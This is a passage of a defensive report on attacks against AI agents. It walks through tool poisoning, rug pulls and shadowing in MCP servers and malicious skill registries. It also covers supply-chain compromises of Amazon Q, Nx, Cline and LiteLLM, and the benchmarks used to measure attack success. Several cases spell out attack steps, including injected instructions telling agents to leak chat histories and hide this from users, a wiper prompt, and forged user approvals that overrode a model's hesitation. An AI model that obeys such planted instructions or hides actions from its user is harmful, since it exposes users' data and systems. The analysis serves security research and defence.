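Checking clicks would also leave other routes open. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) describes how researchers at Forever Security inserted code into the web pages from which five browser assistants receive instructions. They could direct the agent in four of the five, including Claude's. These were demonstrations, and each required the victim to have already installed the attacker's extension.

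Such an extension is dangerous even without an AI agent, but the agent can give it wider access. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension with control of claude.ai could send requests to Claude's desktop program, which runs commands on the computer. When Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, the researchers sent a reassuring reply through the user's own channel and automated the clicks on the approval buttons, and Claude went ahead. The model's caution offered little protection once the attacker could send messages as the user. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire the feature, Claude Dispatch.

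### Concealment

An agent's final answer, such as a summary, is a poor check on whether the agent has been hijacked, because the model writes it after the tools have run and the attacker's instruction can also specify what to leave out. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email was worded as if for a human reader and included an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot then omitted it from the sources it cited. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

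Warnings can also come too late. In SearchLeak, the odd-looking answer appears after the data has gone. Manifold also found that Claude for Chrome has a mode that skips all permission checks and shows a red banner only once the session is running. Outsiders could not switch that mode on directly, but the banner would not have stopped them. Malwarebytes warned that with the forged click, a user might see only a normal-looking interaction or a brief permission request, which people who approve such requests all day may well accept.

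The harness's record of tool calls is better evidence than the model's account of what it did, because ordinary code writes the record. But even that record can miss a theft. In EchoLeak, the browser sent the data out when it loaded an image, so a list of Copilot's own actions would probably have shown a routine search. Memory poisoning is even harder to trace. When the travel assistant recommends the false booking firm, a month has passed since it read the page that supplied the name, and the user may never have seen that page.

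## Malicious tools, connectors and skills

In a supply-chain attack, the harmful code or text is inside something the owner chose to install, such as an MCP server or a skill. When a customer emails the sales manager's assistant, the harness can at least label the email as outside material. But if the manager installs a parcel-tracking connector that an attacker wrote, she has approved it herself. Its code may run on her computer, its tool descriptions enter the context near the developer's instructions, and she may have given it a key to one of her accounts.

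Supply-chain attacks and prompt injection overlap. A malicious connector can steal data with its own code, without deceiving the model, or it can carry text that misleads the model. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description or output, so a poisoned description is a supply-chain attack that works by injection. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, a post published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, which classes the attack as a form of indirect prompt injection.

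### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined tool poisoning with two other techniques. The test connected Cursor, a coding agent, to two MCP servers. One was a legitimate server that could read and send messages through the user's WhatsApp account. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

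1. The user installs the attacker's server. The tool's description mentions only the daily fact, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the server starts, it supplies a new description. Agent software of the time did not tell users about such changes.
3. The new description concerns WhatsApp. It tells the model to send outgoing messages to the attacker's number and to include the recent chat history. As an excuse, it presents the number as a relay that needs the history to check the user's identity. It also tells the model not to bother the user with this detail.
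4. The user asks the agent to send somebody a message. The model has both servers' descriptions in its context and applies the false rule to the honest WhatsApp tool, which delivers the history to the attacker.

Invariant Labs calls the switch in step 2 a "rug pull". It works because the user approves the tool only once, but the server can send a new description each time it starts. The company calls the effect in step 4 "shadowing", because one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. The agent never has to call the fact-of-the-day tool, so a log of its actions would list only WhatsApp calls. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not stop the attack, because the server's code does nothing harmful.

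The company also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim the instructions in a WhatsApp message. The original wording failed, but the attack worked once the researchers made the message imitate the data format around it, and they obtained the user's contacts. They found this version slightly harder and suggested that models may give a tool's output less authority than its description. That would make an installed component more useful to an attacker than an incoming message, but the company published no success rates, and the models it tested date from spring 2025 and are now old.

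### Why the approval prompt did not help

Cursor asked the user to confirm each tool call, so the user had a chance to stop the theft. But the dialog named the WhatsApp tool the user expected, and it showed the recipient as a bare phone number, which few people would check against their contacts. The message appeared to be "Hi" because the stolen history was far to the right, out of view, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

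If the dialog had shown the whole message and the contact's name, an attentive user would have noticed something was wrong. But a dialog shows only what the agent is about to do, not which text led to it. If a poisoned description had changed a delivery date in a message to a customer, the manager would have seen an ordinary message and probably approved it.

Approval can also come too late. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by another security company, points out that tool descriptions influence the model before it has called any tool. For instance, a malicious server's description could tell the model to copy any program code it sees. The model could do this without calling the malicious tool, so the user would have no such call to reject.

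### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, was secretly copying emails to its developer. He had taken the code of Postmark's own server and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put his address in the blind-copy field of every message.

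The agent in this attack called the sending tool correctly, without any prompt injection. The server's code added the extra recipient afterwards, so neither the model's output nor an approval dialog would show it. Koi found the line because its software flags changes in behaviour between versions of a package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

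The damage is much less certain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week and a fifth of the copies in active use. According to The Hacker News (2025), however, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and it had 1,643 downloads in total. OSV published its entry eleven days after the upload, so the months of harvesting that Koi warned about are unlikely. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies already installed.

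### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, runs on users' own computers, where it can execute commands and change files. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warned that unless users isolate OpenClaw, a compromise can affect "basically your entire system". OpenClaw users share skills on a public registry called ClawHub.

In early February, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

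The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own. Their documentation listed another program as a prerequisite. Windows users received it in a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners cannot open. Mac users had to paste a command that downloaded a commercially sold password stealer. The malware was fairly ordinary, and the attack worked whether a person or an agent followed the instructions.

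Other attackers hid the harmful code better. Two skills searched a betting market as advertised, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Koi says reviewers tend to focus on installation steps and would probably miss a malicious line in the middle of working code.

At about the same time, the security company Snyk examined skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*). All 76 contained malicious code patterns, and 91 per cent also used prompt injection. The researchers argue that the injected text prepares an agent to accept code that a person would reject.

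### The Paperclip campaign

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how, on 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. By 5 July skills.sh, a registry of skills stored on GitHub, was recording installs of the copied skills, which were still harmless. The attacker added a malicious setup guide on 11 July, when the leading copied skill was eighth on the registry's trending list.

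The guide's instructions to agents, described as the only supported way to install Paperclip, were to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The command was in a secondary file, which agents open only when a task requires it, so a reviewer who read only the main file would have missed it.

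Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August, while running a batch of skills in a test environment. GitHub and Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, removed them within twelve hours of its report. By then the malicious guide had been available for three weeks. The same attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software, where defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI has attracted attackers for years, and companies such as Amazon scan its new packages.

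The registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the malicious family, but nobody knows how many people lost credentials. Zenity Labs warns that the install total is not a count of victims, because it adds up several skills and one user can install the same skill repeatedly. Individual skills showed close to 300,000 installs each, so the total could reflect a few hundred thousand installations of the whole set. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that download figures can be inflated.

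The Paperclip skills and postmark-mcp both became malicious after people had started to trust them. Some skills make such a change especially easy. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a skill that ran every few hours and fetched new instructions from Moltbook's server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever controls that server could redirect every agent that uses the skill, though they do not accuse the operator of an attack.

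An outsider can also take over an existing skill. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that registries still listed 121 skills from seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could take over. One of these skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

### Honest connectors with weak security

A connector can endanger its users even if its developer means no harm. Many MCP servers run on the internet, and some accept requests from anyone. An outsider can call those servers' tools directly, without having to deceive an agent.

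*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55 per cent required no authentication, 29 per cent used fixed keys, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Some servers don't need a login, such as those that only search public documentation, but the study found that servers without authentication can expose sensitive data.

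In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested how 414 servers responded to hostile requests in July 2026 and found 68 flaws worth reporting. Across a larger set of 640 servers, 687 tools let a caller run commands on the server's machine without any access control. This access is clearly excessive, since most tools need to perform only a few specific operations.

Padilla also reports that 91.8 per cent of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Some of these may have used fixed keys, so the share open to everyone may be lower. In the larger study, about 70 per cent lacked OAuth, but only 40.55 per cent had no authentication. Padilla's sample may also over-represent open servers, since an outsider can test those most easily.

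Some connectors have a flaw called command injection, which works like SQL injection but runs the attacker's command on the computer itself. For example, a connector that converts documents has this flaw if it pastes the file name into a command without checking it. The model chooses the file name, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent can use the flaw to take over the machine the connector runs on, even if the connector was only meant to convert documents.

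*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) screened 119 entries in the public CVE catalogue and confirmed 24 as flaws in MCP software, most of them of high or critical severity. The main types included command injection and path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program access files outside its permitted folder. The flaws affected servers, the agent's side of the connection and developer kits. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which also drew on projects' own security notices and bug reports, collected 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers. Because both papers cover only known flaws, they cannot show what share of all servers is vulnerable.

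### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of malicious skills range from about 0.1 per cent to nearly half. The highest come from automated scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and compared the registries' own security reports. The scanners marked as suspicious 46.8 per cent of skills on ClawHub, 23 per cent on skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory.

To see how many warnings were justified, the researchers examined 2,887 pairs, each made up of a flagged skill and the GitHub project it came from. They checked whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation and how established the project was. Only 15 of these flagged cases, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious. The method may miss some attacks. The Paperclip attacker had copied a complete project, so the skills would have matched the code around them, though the project's recent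 creation might have raised suspicion.

Human review gives much lower figures than the scanners. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed those 157 by hand in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and judged only 95 to be malicious. They considered the others harmless, risky without malicious intent, or unclear.

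ClawHub was much worse in early February, but counts of its malicious skills differ widely. The 341 that Koi counted made up 12 per cent of the registry, while the 76 that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed were about 2 per cent of their sample of 3,984. Neither report explains the difference. Duplicates can also inflate such counts. When Yang and colleagues removed them from one collection of 703 supposedly malicious skills, only 193 remained, of which they confirmed 148.

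Scanners over-count malicious skills mainly because useful skills do some of the same things. The most common cause of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues analysed was access to credentials or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its key to the service that had issued it, which is how a program normally logs in. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own scanner, which flagged 1.75 per cent of 138,133 skills. Those with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools.

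Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. The best combination of scanner and model that Yang and colleagues tested caught 93 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose 100 skills in a registry of 10,000 are malicious. The scanner would catch 93 of them and flag about 624 of the 9,900 harmless skills, so roughly seven of every eight warnings would be false. Users are likely to start ignoring warnings that are so often wrong.

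Scanners also miss attacks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4 per cent of the malicious ones. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners used on ClawHub with human judgements of 180 skills. Each scanner flagged between 22 and 61 per cent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The reviewers were looking for any serious concern, so these are not detection rates for malware alone. Across the registry, the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills.

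### What registries check

Skill registries have search pages, rankings and install counts, like Apple's and Google's phone app stores and Google's Chrome extension store, but they offer weaker protection.

| | Phone app stores | Chrome extension store | Skill registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Apps and updates undergo review before release | Extensions and updates undergo review before release | Some run automated scans, others none |
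| Signing | Required | Required | Not required in February 2026 |
| Limits after installation | The phone isolates apps and controls access to sensitive data | The browser enforces the permissions that the extension requests | A skill usually gets the agent's own access |
| Code from outside the store | Mostly banned | Banned | Common |
| Removal | The company can also disable installed copies | Google can also disable installed copies | The registry removes the listing, but copies remain |

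According to *Trust Without Verification* (2026), publishing a skill in February required a text file and a GitHub account that was at least a week old. The registry did not require a signature or a security review, and agents did not isolate skills by default.

Scanning has since become more common, though not universal. According to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub and skills.sh each use three scanners. SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, uses none. Scanning has not kept malicious skills out. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that two of its authors confirmed 400 skills in seven registries as malicious, 262 of them in registries that already claimed to run security checks.

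The ClawHub registry hosts its skills, so it can examine the files that users will download. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly point to GitHub, where an author can change a skill after it has been listed. Signing would help users confirm who made such a change, and would make it harder for a stranger to pass off a new version of an abandoned skill as the original author's. It would not have stopped the developer of postmark-mcp, who could have signed his own malicious update.

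App stores also let some malicious software through, and browser extensions can hijack agents, as the attacks on Claude for Chrome showed. The largest difference is that after a review fails, a phone can still deny an app access to the user's contacts without knowing whether its developer is honest, whereas a skill rarely comes with a list of permissions for the harness to enforce. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85 per cent of the skills they could read. Only 450 of the 153,986 signs came from a formal declaration; the rest came from the skills' text.

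Users cannot rely on other users to check skills either. In June 2026 ClawHub had 65,175 skills, almost twice as many as in March, and 78 per cent of them had neither a star nor a comment. Removing a reported skill protects only people who have not yet installed it. After the Paperclip campaign, Zenity Labs advised anyone whose agent had run the malicious program to treat the whole computer as compromised.

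## Compromised software around the agent

An owner who installs no skills and connects no MCP servers still depends on a lot of other people's code. The developers of the sales manager's assistant probably built much of its harness from packages, which are ready-made code on registries such as npm and PyPI. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, so installing one may bring in dozens. Agent frameworks supply the loop that calls the model and its tools, and gateways pass requests to the companies that run the models. Editor extensions put a coding agent inside a developer's code editor. Automated build systems test all this software and often publish it.

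A package can run a script as soon as someone installs it, with that person's access. Attackers who want to reach many computers therefore often try to steal a project's publishing token, the credential for uploading new versions to a registry. They can then upload a malicious version, which people who trust the project install as a routine update.

### Why agents raise the stakes

A coding agent with a command line can install packages that nobody asked for. If a program fails because a package is missing, the agent may install it without showing the developer its name, so she has no chance to question it. The package's script then runs with the agent's own access, which is often broad.

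Agents also give attackers more to steal, because the software around them collects keys to AI models and to the systems the agents use. And malware that infects a computer can use an agent already installed there.

### Amazon Q: a prompt inside an official release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive prompt into an official release. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the project's build configuration had more access than it should have. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

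According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that a proposed code change, submitted on 13 July, had got them "admin credentials on a silver platter". The release followed four days later.

The prompt told the agent to clean the system by deleting the user's files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists storage, servers and user accounts among the targets. The agent already had the tools and the developer's credentials, so the attacker did not have to write a program to find and delete all this.

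Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though that total does not show how many received version 1.84.0. The malicious version had passed through the whole release process, but AWS found that the attacker's syntax error had kept the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the release and issued version 1.85.0.

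### Nx: malware that used the victims' own agents

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published versions of Nx that stole secrets. Nx is a tool for building large software projects and had 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm at the time, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*.

The attacker got in through the title of a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can submit. Five days earlier, Nx's developers had added an automated check of these titles. The check pasted the title into a shell command, so it would run any commands that an attacker wrote into the title. Nx explains that the check also ran with permissions that gave access to the project's secrets. The developers removed it from the main branch, but Socket, a company that monitors packages, notes that it remained in outdated branches,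 where the attacker could still trigger it. The attacker used it to steal the npm publishing token. This was ordinary command injection and did not involve deceiving a language model, although Snyk estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written the flawed check.

When installed, the malicious versions ran a script that looked for the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for sensitive files. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that the script started these tools with options that switch off permission requests. The script also collected GitHub and npm tokens itself, according to *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. It tried to make the computer shut down whenever the user opened a new terminal, then posted the stolen data in a public GitHub repository.

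The malware started the agents as the user would and typed the prompt in the user's place. This differs from prompt injection in the sense used so far, where an agent picks up the text while working on something else. A model trained to resist instructions in web pages and emails could recognize such a prompt as malicious only from the request itself. Malware on a developer's computer could search for keys without an agent, but using one lets the attacker describe what to look for instead of programming the search.

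The packages were available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), who thought thousands of developers might have been exposed. Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked data, according to BeyondMachines. GitHub took the public repositories offline. Nx's developers stopped using npm tokens and switched to a system in which npm accepts releases directly from an approved build process, so there is no lasting token to steal.

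### Cline: from a bug report to a published package

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an extension and a command-line program. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort new bug reports on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that an outsider could use the bug-sorting agent to publish software under Cline's name, and he describes the steps of the attack in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026).

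1. The attacker files a bug report, which starts the agent. The workflow pastes the report's title straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The title tells the agent to install a supposed helper package before it continues. The package's address looks like part of Cline's own project but leads to the attacker's copy of it.
3. The agent runs the installation command, which sets off a script inside the package. The model has no chance to inspect the script first.
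4. The agent's job has no publishing tokens and cannot change Cline's code. But it shares a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up builds, with the job that publishes a new version every night. The script fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which makes GitHub discard the genuine files, and puts tampered ones in their place.
5. The nightly job loads the tampered files, and they send its publishing tokens to the attacker.
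6. The attacker publishes a malicious version of Cline. The nightly tokens work for the main releases too.

Prompt injection gets the attacker only as far as step 3. The attacker then carries out an ordinary attack on a build system, which leads to a supply-chain attack on people who have never seen the bug report. The agent lets the attacker go from the injection to the build system because it reads text from strangers and runs commands inside the project's infrastructure. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concludes that this arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

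The first steps of the Cline attack resemble those of the Nx attack, in which developers also inserted a title written by a stranger where it could run as a command. Nx's developers could have fixed their check by passing the title to the shell as plain data. Language models have no equivalent fix, but Cline's developers could have denied the agent command-line access, which it hardly needed to sort bug reports.

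Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and it worked every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, wrote several more times without an answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him that it had revoked all the old tokens. On 17 February, someone used the npm token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

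The thief probably acted before Khan's article was published. Michael Bargury, another security researcher, recovered a deleted bug report from an archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). A stranger had filed it on 28 January with a prompt injection in its title, closely modelled on tests Khan had run in a public repository. About five minutes later the stranger closed the report and changed its title to "user error". Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds over the following days. The evidence fits the attack chain well but is circumstantial, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

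The only change in version 2.3.0 was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill registry attackers had filled with malware that same month. The release stayed available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a blog post that LWN summarised in March 2026, reports roughly 4,000 downloads, which may not equal the number of machines. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start it. Bargury suspects that a bug hunter did it to prove a point.

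The same access could have done far more damage with a different payload. Until 9 February, the exposed tokens included those for Cline's editor extension, and Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs. Cline checked every release from the period and found no others that were unauthorised. It has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and removed the cache from jobs that handle publishing credentials.

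### LiteLLM: an agent's token opens the release pipeline

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that organisations use to send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It holds the API keys for all these providers, which makes it an attractive target, and attackers compromised its releases twice in 2026.

Attackers apparently reached LiteLLM in March through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for known flaws. They had compromised Trivy on 19 March, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through npm packages and another security scanner to LiteLLM five days later. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing its release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords,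 and stayed up for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM also warns that people may have installed them without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. Trend Micro attributes the discovery to luck, since a bug in the malware made computers crash.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks, but in October an attacker got the new process to publish malware. The attack traced back to 27 May, when somebody at the company accidentally put the master key to its agent platform in a public repository. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), staff noticed the mistake and overwrote the file but never revoked the key.

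The platform was an experiment in which agents proposed code changes on GitHub. They needed permission to submit proposals, but the platform held a token with the full powers of the organisation's owner. On 10 October the attacker used the leaked key to enter the platform and took the token. The attacker then used it to run jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

Releases normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release process at a malicious repository and used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang concedes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

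Version 1.107.0 therefore came with a valid signature. After the Nx attack, the developers had been able to tell from the lack of signed build records that the packages did not come from their own build system. A user who checked LiteLLM's signature in October would have confirmed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the file.

Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, even one that did not use LiteLLM, and that it also installed a backdoor. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the malware took the gateway's stored model keys and the tokens of AI developer tools, among much else. The company removed the release from PyPI after about an hour and 45 minutes. Removing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies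 of the program, took almost an hour longer because staff had to wake the people with access. Neely (2026) remarked in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that ten days later nobody knew how many systems had installed the release.

Some LiteLLM users are exposed even without a malicious release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6 per cent accepted a default master key or required no login.

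### Packages that do not exist

A coding agent can also try to install a package that doesn't exist, because language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker who learns which names they invent can register one and wait for an agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering common misspellings of popular package names.

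In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages the models named against PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average was at least 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for openly available ones. An invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real, so the true rates could be higher.

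The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43 per cent of cases, the same name appeared every time. This repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate of invented names, because a name that a model invents only once is not worth registering.

These percentages are out of date, because the study tested models from 2023 and 2024 that couldn't check the code they wrote. Current agents can find out that a package doesn't exist by searching a registry or trying to install it. This catches invented names that nobody has registered, but once an attacker has registered a name, the search finds the package and the installation succeeds. To avoid these packages, an agent would have to judge whether a package is trustworthy, for example by checking its age and who maintains it.

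### What is old and what is new

Stolen tokens, excessive permissions and malicious updates were familiar problems before anyone deployed an agent, and they still cause large attacks that involve no agent. In May 2026 a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which belonged to the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because its code contacts Mistral's service directly instead of loading the package. Neither of LiteLLM's own compromises required anyone to fool a model, and revoking one leaked key in May would have closed the route the attacker took in October.

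Agents let attackers use plain-language instructions to do things that used to require code. Such instructions were part of the payload in the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, and they probably let the attacker into Cline's build system. Khan notes that attackers previously had to get that access by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or tampering with the build process. Package names invented by models are also new, although attackers exploit them in the same way as typing errors in typosquatting. A name that a popular model keeps inventing can catch many of its users, while a typing error catches one person at a time.

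## How often attacks succeed in tests

To measure how often an attack works, researchers attack an agent hundreds or thousands of times in a simulated environment. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The same model can have a rate close to zero in one test and above 30 per cent in another.

### What a success rate measures

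A test scenario needs a task from the user, a place where the attacker can insert text, and a harmful action that counts as a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of one marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

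An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both. In its coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56 per cent), but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5 per cent). The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from a single hostile message, while the rate per scenario is closer to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

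Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. A fixed test replays attacks written in advance, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to resist injections and tested them both ways. Attacks written in advance succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, according to Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Adaptive attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries hijacked up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks. The choice of tasks explains part of that gap, because the researchers picked 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model.

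He and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers call an attacker "adaptive" if it knows how the defence works, while security specialists use the word for one that refines an attack by trying it repeatedly. Anthropic's coding attacker had refined its attacks by testing them on earlier models, in the same 40 scenarios, before the company used it on Opus 5. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

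Some tests cover only the model, and others include the safeguards that a product adds, such as a program that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Results from tests with safeguards are more relevant to people who use the finished product. A programmer who builds an agent on the bare model may not have those safeguards.

The success rate also depends on the type of agent. In February 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed every time. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. A company that chose an office assistant by its coding score could badly underestimate the risk of attack.

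A setting such as extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, can make attacks more or less likely to succeed. With extended thinking, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in Anthropic's coding test (7.03 per cent of attempts, against 17.44 per cent without it) but more often in the browser test (31.5 per cent, against 17.8 per cent).

### Repeated tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single try fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

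1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This formula can be checked against results from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan built its current benchmark with government institutes and AI developers, using 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic published how often an attacker succeeds within one try and within fifteen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

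| Model | Success in one try (per cent) | Number of tries | Formula predicts (per cent) | Measured (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 38 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63 |

The formula predicts too many successes in every case. For Opus 5, rounding may account for much of the small gap, since a true single-try rate of 0.15 per cent would give a prediction of 2.2 per cent. Rounding cannot explain the gaps for Opus 4.5 after 100 tries or for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable version of GPT-5.6.

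The tries are not independent, because some scenarios are much weaker than others. If eight of ten scenarios resist every attack and each try in the other two succeeds 15.5 per cent of the time, the average single-try rate is 3.1 per cent, the same as Sol's. After fifteen tries, the attacker has a 92 per cent chance of success in each weak scenario and none in the others, which averages 18 per cent. That is close to the 20 per cent measured for Sol and far below the formula's 38. Sol's weaknesses may not follow this exact pattern, but any uneven spread across scenarios makes the fifteen-try rate lower than the formula's.

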